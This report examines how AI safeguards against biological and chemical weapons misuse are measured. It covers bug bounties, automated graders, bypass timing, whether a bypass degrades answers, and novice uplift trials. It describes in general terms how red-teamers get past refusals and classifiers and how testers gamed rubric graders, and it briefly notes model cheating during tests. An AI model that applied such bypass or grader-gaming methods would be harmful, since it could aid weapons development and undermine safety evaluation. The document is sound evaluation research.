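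When Sharma and colleagues applied that stricter standard, no single report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their reports. These figures probably understate what the participants could have done, since the bounty paid in full for half the detail. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks.

The scoring also gives every point equal weight, so an answer with half the points could be missing only background, or could be missing the step that everything else depends on. Because the rubric lists what the helpful-only model usually writes, an error the model makes consistently can earn credit.

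Outside testers often have no helpful-only version of the model they are attacking. FAR.AI instead built its rubrics from the answers of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model whose refusals it had bypassed, using ten answers per question. If the model under test knows more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it could give a correct and dangerous answer that contains few of the rubric's points. FAR.AI added scores for how fully the answer complies with the harmful request and how directly it addresses the tester's goal. To count as a bypass, an answer has to score at least 0.75 out of 1 on each of these and at least 0.5 on the rubric.

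AISI's general standard appears stricter than Anthropic's. AISI says its universal bypasses extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards, though it gives no figure for "close". But its comparison of ten minutes with more than seven hours measured only compliance, so the times AISI reports may be based on different standards.

| Test | Questions | Number one method must answer | Standard for each answer |
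|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | 10, CBRN | 10 | Half the average helpful-only score |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty | 10, biology and chemistry | 10 | A successful answer, not defined further |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty | 5, biology | 5 | A successful answer, not defined further |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | 72 per domain | 54 | 0.75 for compliance and for relevance, 0.5 on the rubric |
| AISI's general standard | Not given | "A range" of requests | Accuracy close to that of an unprotected model |

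Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many claims about which system is safer rest on success rates that do not measure the same thing. For example, in an automated test of later classifiers, Sharma and colleagues accepted answers that covered a quarter of the topics in a typical helpful-only response, provided at least two were harmful and the answer addressed the original question. A success rate from that test is not comparable with one from the bounty in the same paper.

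### Who grades the answers

Testers who grade their own work can decide when the timing ends, and their idea of harm may differ from the developer's, as it did in the red-teaming of ChatGPT agent. A language model that grades with a fixed rubric is faster and more consistent, but testers can learn to satisfy the rubric without getting useful help from the model they are testing.

In Anthropic's bounty, most of the highest-scoring reports exploited the grading. Some participants changed questions until they were about something apparently harmless, and the answers still shared enough vocabulary with the rubric to pass. Others obtained very long answers, which matched more rubric points simply because of their length. Anthropic's researchers read high-scoring answers and found that many lacked the context a person would need to act on them.

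The nine reports that answered more than six questions therefore probably overstate how far participants got past the safeguards. Participants also spent part of the 3,000 hours satisfying a grader that no real attacker would face, so the safeguards themselves withstood less than 3,000 hours of attack. Anthropic judged the value of the high-scoring answers itself, after it knew the results. Outside experts who did not know which answers had passed would have given a more convincing judgement.

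A follow-up experiment helps to separate failures caused by the safeguards from failures with other causes. Sharma and colleagues put a random tenth of the requests from the programme to several versions of the system. Even the helpful-only model produced a passing answer only about 16% of the time, probably because participants had altered the questions so much. Refusal training reduced the rate to about 14%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers made a large difference, but most of the requests would have failed without any safeguards, so the safeguards should not be credited with every failure.

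To check its automated graders, FAR.AI had five members of its red team, none acting as subject experts, label 600 answers by hand. The graders agreed with them on 89% of the answers. The graders passed 2.3% of the answers that people had judged unsuccessful and missed 23.6% of those that people had judged successful.

The graders missed 33% of the successes in biology. At that error rate, a method that succeeded on all 72 biology questions would receive credit for about 48, or 67%, and miss the universal bypass threshold of 54, or three quarters. The 33% estimate comes from only about 60 successful biology answers, and the graders may miss fewer of the most complete ones. FAR.AI did record universal biology bypasses on Grok 4.3, so a strong method can reach the threshold. Still, finding no universal bypass in biology is weaker evidence than it looks. FAR.AI acknowledges that its tests may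 have produced more bypasses than its graders recognised, but argues that the errors don't change how the models compare with each other.

Two automated graders can also give the same answer different verdicts. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used graders and notes that each has its own built-in definition of success. *JailMeter* (2026), which proposes a new grader, tested eight existing methods on one dataset and found that their performance varied substantially. A simple judging prompt and a general-purpose safety classifier both missed successful attacks.

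A grading model may refuse to grade an answer because the answer is harmful. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), the main grader refused on 240 of 8,003 answers (3%). Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence. The refusals are concentrated among successful attacks, so counting them as failures makes safeguards look stronger than they are.

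If the grader misses a success in a timed test, the tester keeps working and the recorded time is too long. Organisers can correct this later if they save every answer and the time the tester obtained it. Someone with the right scientific training can then review the answers near the pass mark, including rejected ones, and move the stopping point if necessary.

### Whether the result must repeat

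A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so one good answer may be luck. Sharma and colleagues count a method as a universal bypass only if it works reliably. In the bounty, if at least two answers in a report passed, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges from its records and graded them again. This check would expose an invented answer, but it does not show that the method would work again.

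FAR.AI tested its methods again on new questions. It first tried each of 1,500 candidate methods on eight questions per domain. If a method succeeded on at least four, FAR.AI tried it on 24 different questions. If it succeeded on at least 12 of those, FAR.AI tried it on the full set of 72.

With so many candidates, some weak methods will do well at first by chance. A method that works on a quarter of questions has about an 11% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight, but a less than 1% chance of then succeeding on at least 12 of 24 new questions. If FAR.AI had stopped after the first round, it could have counted many such methods as successes.

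A similar problem arises when human testers know all the questions from the start, as they did in Anthropic's bounty. Someone who spends several days adjusting a method to ten known questions may produce one that works on those ten and few others. Organisers can hold back some questions until the tester claims success, then try the method on them in new conversations and start the clock again if it fails.

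The organisers should also report how often the method works, because an unreliable method slows an attacker down and makes them easier to detect. If it works on half of tries, an attacker needs about 20 requests to get ten answers.

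## Judging how much help the extracted content gives

A tester who gets past the safeguards may get an answer that is of little use to someone who wants a weapon. To judge its value, organisers need to know whether the model complied, whether the answer is correct, whether a novice could act on it, and whether it adds anything to what the novice could have found elsewhere. Many tests establish only that the model complied, and it is easy to assume the other three without checking them.

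A model can comply with a request and still give a wrong answer. Joe Torres helped run a laboratory trial of AI assistance at Active Site, a research non-profit. He said that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Novices have difficulty noticing such errors. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, participants who used models and said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average. Zhang and colleagues also observed that a plausible wrong answer often obstructs users more than a refusal does. A determined user who is refused will try another route, while a wrong answer wastes their effort. A tester may therefore count an answer as a success when it would have wasted weeks of a real novice's time.

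The usability of an answer also depends on who reads it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from models than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. A test that judges usability only for novices could miss the people who benefit most.

Whether an answer adds anything depends on what the organisers compare it with. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants with access to models did better than those without on seven of the eight question sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, both groups received the key published paper, and the group without models scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.53). Zhang and colleagues suspect the paper left the models little to add, although some refusals and a missing part of the instructions make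 that result less certain.

Developers can also compare a new model with an existing one. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam, its new model, or Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. This comparison shows whether releasing Beam would give novices more help than they can already get, whereas a comparison with the internet alone shows how much AI helps overall. If each new model is only slightly more helpful than the last, every release can look harmless while the total help available keeps growing.

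### Five ways of judging an answer

| Method | What it can show | Cost | Main errors | Information hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model grades the answer | Compliance, and some errors of fact | Low | Rewards length and shared vocabulary, and misses some successes | The rubric lists what a dangerous answer contains |
| A subject expert reads the answer | Correctness | Scarce specialists' time | Experts disagree, and may overestimate novices | More people see the harmful text |
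| Comparison with a helpful-only model | How much help the safeguards removed | Usually needs the developer's cooperation | Treats the unprotected model's mistakes as correct | Creates complete harmful answers |
| Benchmark scores under the bypass | Whether the bypass makes the model less accurate | Low once a bypass exists | Harmless questions may not behave like harmful ones | Low if the questions are harmless |
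| A controlled trial with people | Usability and added help | Months of work and many participants | Often too small, and soon out of date | Participants learn relevant skills |

Grading by a language model is the only affordable option when a test produces thousands of answers, but there were grading errors in Anthropic's bounty. Sharma and colleagues also warn that rubrics sometimes fail to separate general information from specific instructions someone could act on, which is the distinction that matters most for uplift.

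AISI checked its automated judge against laboratory results. Two grading models scored protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, from 1 to 10. A score below five meant that the protocol lacked at least one essential component. AISI then tested selected protocols in a laboratory. This is a better check than agreement with human graders, who may make the same mistakes as the judge, but it is slow and works only for procedures that are safe to perform.

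Experts can spot subtle errors that a fixed rubric misses, and can say which omissions would make a protocol fail. The rubric in Reflection's trial had 14 items that a workable protocol should contain. Experts weighted the items by importance, and the scoring accounted for the order of the items, so a missing step that others relied on could lower the score more than a missing detail. However, only one expert graded the final protocols, so it's unknown how much another expert's scores would have differed.

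Experts may also be poor judges of what novices can do. Before the results of Active Site's trial were known, a group of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of participants with access to models would finish the core tasks, as would 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. An expert who reads a correct protocol and concludes that a novice could follow it may be making the same mistake.

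Comparing the extracted content with a helpful-only model's answer shows only how much of the unprotected model's help got through. If that model's answer is no better than a textbook, a tester can match it completely and the bypass still gives them nothing beyond the textbook.

All of these methods except the benchmark can require someone to produce, store or read dangerous material. Stand-in questions can reduce this danger, because the safeguards block them but their answers would give an attacker no real help. Sharma and colleagues used ten such questions, a sensible precaution when inviting 405 outsiders to extract the answers.

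Stand-in questions make it harder to judge uplift. The safeguards may block them more or less strictly than real questions, and a correct answer to a harmless question doesn't prove that the model can answer the dangerous one correctly. Organisers can have outside testers develop the bypass on stand-in questions and a few vetted experts then use it on real ones. The experts' results would show whether the measured time applies to dangerous content, without giving that content to every participant.

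### Whether a bypass makes the answers worse

Some bypasses give the model extra work before it can reach the question, and its answers get worse. *The Jailbreak Tax* tested eight attacks on older models, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found accuracy losses from almost nothing to more than 90%. Other studies found that many answers obtained through bypasses were vague or made up. If this were true of all models, a short time to bypass would often make a model look more dangerous than it is.

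More recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that stronger models lose much less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, collected 28 bypasses from Anthropic's bug bounty, expert red-teamers and published research. They applied them to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions on biology and scientific reasoning. For each bypass and question set, they tried ten ways of asking for the answer, kept the best score, and compared it with the same model's score without a bypass.

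On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7% (7.1 points). Even with a bypass, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher on every question set than Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

The losses depended on the task as well as the model. Across all models, they averaged 12.0% on the question set that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. They also tended to be larger for bypasses that added more text to the request. In a preliminary test on a task that required a series of actions, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average under some of the bypasses. A weapons project involves planning and troubleshooting as well as recalling facts, so the 7.7% average may understate how much a bypass would reduce the model's usefulness for such a project.

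For a risk assessment, though, the average loss matters less than the loss under the best available method. Most of the 28 bypasses don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. One that does is an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Against the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers, it got between 92% and 100% of harmful biology requests past the classifier, and accuracy fell by less than 5%.

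Zhu and colleagues studied only one family of models and assumed that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They also used the answer key to pick the best of ten ways of asking, which a real attacker could not do. A bypass that leaves multiple-choice scores intact might still spoil a long protocol, since one wrong detail can be enough.

They recommend that developers' safety cases for leading models should not assume that a bypass will degrade the answers. The results support this for questions that mainly require knowledge. For longer tasks, the loss may be real, but a developer would need to measure it for the particular model and bypass before relying on it. In a timed test, organisers can check for this loss with little effort by running a set of harmless questions through each successful method. The first method to succeed may damage the answers, in which case its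 time is a poor measure of how long an attacker would need to get the model's full help.

### What trials with people have found

Controlled trials are the most direct way to test whether people can use the answers and whether the answers help them more than other sources would. Organisers give one group access to models, withhold it from a similar group, and compare what the two achieve. Results so far differ sharply between paper exercises and laboratory work.

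The effects on written work are large. When AISI asked non-experts to write protocols for recovering a virus, those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 2.8 to 7.9, and even the lower end is a substantial effect.

AISI reports the odds ratio of 4.7 without the success rates, so a reader can't tell how much higher the success rate was with models. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would imply about 34% for the group with models, or 3.4 times the rate. If 50% had succeeded, it would imply about 82%, or 1.6 times the rate.

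The same problem affects the headline result of Zhang and colleagues, who describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is also an odds ratio, and accuracy actually rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. That is still a large gain, and on three of the four question sets with an expert comparison, novices with models outscored experts who had only the internet. But on a molecular biology set, the best model alone scored 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 scored by novices using models. A model's own benchmark score can therefore overstate how much a novice would get from it after bypassing its safeguards.

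Active Site's trial tested whether such gains carry over to a laboratory. One of the researchers on the trial came from METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities. METR (2026) recounts that by early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a novice could use that ability to get physical results.

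*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, describes how Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either only the internet or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

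Four of the 77 participants with access to models finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times.

The result is uncertain because very few people in either group succeeded. Active Site had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate it saw in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The result is therefore weak evidence that models gave no help, though it counts against very large effects.

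The intermediate results suggest modest help. Of the participants with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

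The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers, so the trial comes close to measuring what novices would have gained from a complete bypass of the leading models of mid-2025. It leaves out some difficulties that a real attacker would face, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks.

It is less clear why help on paper did so little in the laboratory. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Incorrect advice was another barrier. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave wrong advice. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate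 advice, so a repeat of the trial with current models might show more uplift. But better advice doesn't guarantee better results, and no laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been completed and published by early November 2026.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence because the simplest routes to harm need only basic skills. They draw on their own experience rather than a trial. Active Site's results partly support their argument, since more than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But few participants in either group finished the full sequence.

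AISI reports that novices in its own studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear link between model use and success. AISI's finding is hard to interpret without success rates or a comparison group, because participants who used the model more may also have been more motivated.

Smaller trials have also had mixed results. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a randomised exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, both published in 2024, found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, which contributed to its decision to protect Opus 4 more strictly. Yet an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people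 found no evidence of uplift, and the results of another group's ten-person pilot favoured the AI group, but the pilot was too small to be conclusive.

Reflection's November 2026 trial is the newest. It involved only written work and did not produce a statistically significant result. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

Much of the shortage of good evidence is due to the time these trials take. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or roughly 22,600 hours in total, and the trial was still too small to answer its main question. A developer that updates its safeguards every few weeks cannot repeat such a trial for each version. It will usually have to measure bypass time on the current system and take its estimate of uplift from a trial of older models.

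### From partial answers to a finished project

Safeguards may let some useful content through while blocking the rest. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to estimate how much a partial leak would help with a long project. The attacker must complete all *N* steps of the project. An answer as detailed as the helpful-only model's gives a 95% chance of completing a step, an answer with half the detail gives 50%, and anything less gives 5%.

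Based on the best participant's results in the bounty, the model assumes that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of steps and half the detail on the other 40%. The chance of completing one step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77

compared with 0.95 for an attacker using an unprotected model. For a project of ten steps, the chance of finishing falls from about 60% (0.95¹⁰) to about 7% (0.77¹⁰), so the safeguards reduce completions about eightfold. For 50 steps, it falls from about 8% to about two in a million, a reduction of about 36,000 times. A modest difference at each step becomes enormous because the model multiplies it 50 times.

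Sharma and colleagues state a median reduction of about 100,000 times for 50 steps. The difference from 36,000 may come from the choice of average. A typical attacker would get half the detail on 20 of the 50 steps and face a reduction of about 380,000 times (1.9²⁰), while a few lucky ones get more full answers and raise the average chance of finishing. Both results are within a factor of four of the published figure, and that discrepancy is small compared with the effect of changing the assumptions.

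The table changes one assumption at a time. Where retries are possible, the attacker with the unprotected model gets them too.

| Assumption | Reduction over 10 steps | Reduction over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original model | 8 times | 36,000 times |
| Full detail on 80% of steps instead of 60% | 2.7 times | 145 times |
| One retry at each failed step, using the same answer | 2.8 times | 190 times |
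| One retry at each failed step, with a new answer from the model | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| One attacker in 100 has a universal bypass | 7.6 times | 100 times |
| 60% of attackers get full detail on every step, and 40% get half the detail on every step | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |

The second row matters because the 60% comes from one person's results on ten questions. Two more full answers would have lowered the estimated reduction for a long project from 36,000-fold to 145-fold.

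The last row shows how much the result depends on assuming that the steps are independent. The average chance of completing a step is still 0.77, but the successes are now concentrated in the same attackers. Most attackers get everything they need, so the safeguards prevent only 40% of completions. Real results probably lie between these extremes, because a method that works on one question often works on similar ones.

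A universal bypass is the clearest case of this dependence. An attacker who has one gets full detail throughout, so the safeguards no longer reduce their chance of finishing. If one attacker in 100 has one, the safeguards cannot cut the average chance of finishing across all attackers by more than a factor of 100, however long the project. The 36,000-fold figure therefore assumes that nobody finds a universal bypass, but the red-teaming was meant to test whether someone could.

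Some of the assumptions make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Sharma and colleagues took their figures from the best of more than 100 participants. These participants received feedback that a real attacker would not get, and their answers went to a grader that was easy to mislead. The model also does not account for the possibility that an unnoticed error in an early step could spoil several later ones.

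The 5% chance of completing a step without useful answers looks too low, at least for some kinds of work. At that rate, a person would finish a ten-step project about once in ten trillion attempts. Five of Active Site's participants finished its core tasks with only the internet, although they could retry as often as they liked. If attackers can fill the gaps in a partial answer from other sources, blocking the model lowers their chance of success by less than the 5% figure implies.

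Retries may be the most important omission, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts could probably recover from some errors by asking further questions. Suppose an attacker can always recognise a failed step and try again with a new answer. The attacker then eventually finishes a 50-step project with either model, after about 53 attempts on average with the unprotected one and about 65 with the safeguarded one, so the safeguards add only about 23% more attempts. How much time that adds depends on whether an attempt takes a few minutes at a keyboard or several weeks in a laboratory, and a novice who can't recognise a failure won't know to try again.

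## Timing the work

A bypass test measures how long an attacker must work at the keyboard to get past the safeguards. Two teams can do the same work and report very different times if they start or stop the clock at different points or count in different units.

### What the clock should include

Testers do five kinds of work to develop a universal bypass. They learn the system by reading its documentation, finding out what it blocks, and working out which layer blocked them. They then look for a method that gets one forbidden answer, make it reliable enough to work on other questions and in new conversations, run it on every test question, and check the answers.

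Suppose two red-teamers attack one model's biology safeguards and keep the log below. The figures are invented. Person-hours cover all the pair's working time, including meetings and waiting for the model to respond. Active hours cover only the attack, including reading and thinking. A flag is a request that the safeguards blocked or marked for review.

| Stage | Calendar days | Person-hours | Active hours | Queries | Flags | Cost of queries |
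|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the system | 2 | 10 | 6 | 40 | 5 | $1 |
| Finding a method | 4 | 24 | 15 | 600 | 210 | $18 |
| Making it reliable | 3 | 14 | 9 | 400 | 90 | $12 |
| Running all the questions | 1 | 3 | 2 | 60 | 6 | $3 |
| Checking the answers | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Total | 12 | 56 | 36 | 1,100 | 311 | $34 |

Depending on which cell they quote, the pair needed 15 hours, 56 hours or 12 days, or spent $34.

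The total should include time spent learning the system, because an outside attacker would have to learn it too. Experienced testers, however, have done much of this learning before the test begins. Davies said in December 2025 that his team had been attacking leading models for two years, and it would make no sense to add those years to the time for one system. A workable rule is to start the clock when testers first receive information about the target and to describe their earlier experience separately.

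Help from the developer, such as the policy guidance and monitor access that OpenAI gave AISI, can also shorten this stage.

Testers who already know a method distort the timing. If the method works at once, the recorded time includes applying it but not developing it. Organisers can ask testers to list their existing methods and software before timing starts, then report the time to apply a known method separately from the time to develop a new one. The first time is relevant to an attacker who copies a method from a forum, and the second to one who has nothing to copy.

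Running all the questions can take a long time even when the safeguards block nothing. At three minutes per answer, a set of 72 questions takes 3.6 hours if a tester runs them one after another. A slower model would appear better protected than it is, so this stage also needs its own line in the log.

The measured time should include the tester's own checking of answers, because a real attacker also has to judge whether an answer is worth using. It should exclude formal grading, which is the organisers' task. The organisers can stop the clock at the moment the model gave the last answer needed, provided the grader later passes the full set. If the grader rejects the set, the tester resumes from the time already on the clock.

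### Safes and story filters

Manufacturers have long sold safes by how long they take to break into. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, rates burglary-resistant safes by "net working time". A safe rated TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of attack with a specified range of tools, and the clock runs only while the testers are working on the safe. The standard also defines entry, such as opening the door or making a hole of a stated size. The rating therefore specifies the tools, the time and what counts as success, whereas published times for bypassing language model safeguards rarely specify all three.

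The comparison with safes has limits. Anyone can reuse a universal bypass, whereas cutting open one safe does not open others of the same design. Planning also makes up much more of the work in attacking a language model than in breaking into a safe. Counting only the minutes testers spend sending requests would leave out most of the effort, so active time should include reading and thinking.

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, timed attacks on a language model system in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). The system wrote continuations of stories, and a filter was meant to reject any in which someone got hurt. Contractors looked for passages that described an injury but got past the filter. Redwood then trained the filter on such passages and timed the search again. The average time to find one rose from 13 to 26 minutes for contractors who had software to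 help them edit passages, and from 20 to 44 minutes for those without it.

The software shortened the search by more than a third, but giving the filter extra training roughly doubled the search time whether or not contractors used the software. The ratio between the two filters' search times was therefore more stable than the times themselves. Redwood could measure averages because contractors found many separate failures. A universal bypass takes much longer to find, so testers usually record only one or two search times per system.

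### Choosing the unit

| Unit | What it helps to estimate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | How soon a bypass might appear after release | Includes nights and weekends, and shrinks as a team grows |
| Person-hours | How much labour an attack needs | Adds up people who may have duplicated each other's work |
| Active time | How much work the safeguards caused | Depends on testers recording breaks honestly |
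| Queries | How much traffic the developer could notice | Software can send thousands while a person sends ten |
| Moderation flags | How likely the attacker is to lose the account | Depends on the developer's thresholds and on how careful testers are |
| Money | What an attacker would have to pay | Often leaves out wages and the cost of building tools |

Calendar time and person-hours can differ greatly. The 19 biologists who tested GPT-5 worked over a period of ten days and spent about 380 hours in total. The campaign lasted less than two weeks but took the equivalent of more than two months of full-time work by one person. When testers keep no time sheets, organisers sometimes estimate their hours from usage logs, which adds another source of error.

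Active person-hours are probably the best single unit for comparing safeguards, because they exclude delays unrelated to the defences. They work less well when software does most of the attacking. A journalist who visited AISI's red team watched it use a custom algorithm to send one model thousands of automated prompts until it answered, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Starting such a program takes a person a few minutes of active time, but the program may then do more than a person could in a month.

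Machine time can be recorded separately from human time. In its system card for the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated search (a GPU is the kind of chip that runs the models). A thousand GPUs would take about 29 days to do that much computing. The total gives some idea of how hard OpenAI looked for weaknesses, but it can't be converted into the hours a human tester would need.

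Flags matter because they indicate how much account bans would hinder an attack. In the same system card, OpenAI says it worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because frequent refusals or bans would slow down anyone who needs repeated help. Suppose one tester finds a bypass in three hours with 300 flags, and another finds one in ten hours with five flags. The first method looks much quicker when bans are switched off, but with bans on, the first tester might never finish, and the second method would be the greater worry.

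The number of turns, or messages in a conversation, is sometimes used as a measure too. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco researchers bypassed the filters of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. Five turns may take two minutes to type, but the count leaves out the work of deciding what to type.

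If organisers give each tester a timer and save the time of every request, they can report active hours, queries and flags for each stage, rather than just one of these, with little extra effort.

### AISI's timings

AISI has published the most detailed comparison of bypass times for biological safeguards. It tested two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, and found a universal bypass for each. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability in the earlier system. Bypassing the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. AISI describes this as about 40 times as much expert effort, though a ratio based on two systems is very uncertain.

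The two times measure different kinds of work. The ten minutes exclude the time originally spent discovering the public vulnerability, while the seven hours include developing a new one. If the first developer had blocked that known method, its system would have resisted for longer, but nobody knows how much longer. The comparison does show that a person with access to public methods could get past the earlier system almost immediately, whereas AISI's expert could not do the same with the later one.

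AISI and Davies also compared times in other ways.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, two systems released six months apart | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Biology, recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biology | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Open weights against a well-defended hosted model | "Very fast" | Many hours |

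Some of the 40-fold increase could come from comparing a careless developer with a careful one, since recent models from different developers already differed by a factor of about ten. When the UK government announced AISI's results, it said the time had risen from minutes to several hours "between model generations", but AISI doesn't name the two systems or say that one developer made both. AISI also points to developers' decisions about which of their systems get the strongest defences.

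AISI gives no number in its text for open-weight models, but says that attacks on them are about as quick as attacks on poorly defended hosted systems or on categories that developers have not protected. A summary published with Davies's talk calls open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise, but that figure does not appear in the transcript. If the comparison is with the five-hour result, compromising an open-weight model would take about 20 minutes. AISI says hosted models can also become easier to attack when the developer lets customers train them further or use them without some of the safeguards.

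Bypass times may be the wrong measure for some open-weight models. AISI has seen early evidence that developers can prevent a model from learning certain harmful information by removing data before training. A tester could get past such a model's refusals in minutes but learn nothing useful from its answers. The short time would make the model look dangerous even if the developer's precaution had worked.

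Where AISI reports the times, it does not say how many people worked on each system, how many attempts failed, or whether the hours include breaks and automated searches. It refers to "an expert red-teamer", which suggests one person but doesn't rule out several taking turns. Readers need these details to judge the times, because the fastest time among five experts would mean something different from the time of the only expert who tried.

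The testers also change. Davies said whenever defenders made progress, his team responded with more sophisticated attacks. If a 2025 team is better than a 2024 team, the increase in time understates the improvement in safeguards, because a system that takes the 2025 team seven hours would have taken the 2024 team longer. The opposite error is possible if the team spent weeks building software for one system and reused it on the next without counting those weeks. Retesting an old system with the new team would help separate the two effects, if the developer still has the old version.

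### Newer figures from 2026

As of late November 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 figures still appear to be the most detailed public timings for biological safeguards. No newer timings appear in the titles on the institute's list of red-team posts up to 23 November. The 2026 posts on that list cover automated attacks, cheating by models during tests, and whether monitors can detect misbehaving AI agents.

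A more recent figure, for cybersecurity, comes from The Star, which reported in May 2026 that Davies's team had got OpenAI's newest ChatGPT to provide hacking tips in about six hours. This is much longer than the ten minutes Davies had given for requests outside biology, possibly because OpenAI had strengthened its cyber safeguards in the meantime. But the article doesn't say what standard the tips had to meet or whether the method was universal, and the two figures may come from models by different developers. The six-hour figure also doesn't measure how long it takes to get past safeguards for biology or chemistry.

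Several organisations now publish success rates for their tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that an attack gets past the safeguards in one attempt. It covers 54 models and reports chemical and biological misuse separately. In November 2026, the rates for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon were 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical misuse.

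These rates are useful for comparing models under the same attacks, but they can't replace a measured time. If every attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of success, an attacker would need about 12 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 1.4%, the attacker would need about 49. Real attempts are not independent, because a person learns from each failure and because every attack in the set may fail on some questions. Attempts also vary in length. A copied prompt takes seconds, while a long conversation can take an hour.

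OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card includes a similar measure for biology. To prepare for models with more dangerous capabilities, red-teamers attempted six new tasks that stand in for steps towards a novel biological threat. The safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts in an early test. If each prompt had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, someone whose account stayed open for five of them would have about a 29% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.935⁵). Finishing a project that needs dozens of answers would be far less likely, unless the attacker found a method that worked repeatedly.

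In its account of preparing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity bypass tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests a substantial improvement in the model's own refusals, but the rates don't measure how many hours a skilled tester would need to find a request that gets past them.

### FAR.AI's price for a bypass

For the leaderboard it published in July 2026, FAR.AI built software that combines known attack components, tried 1,000 random combinations against each of four models, and recorded what the queries cost. It also tried 500 combinations that an experienced red-teamer put together by hand. The questions covered chemistry, biology, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyber attacks.

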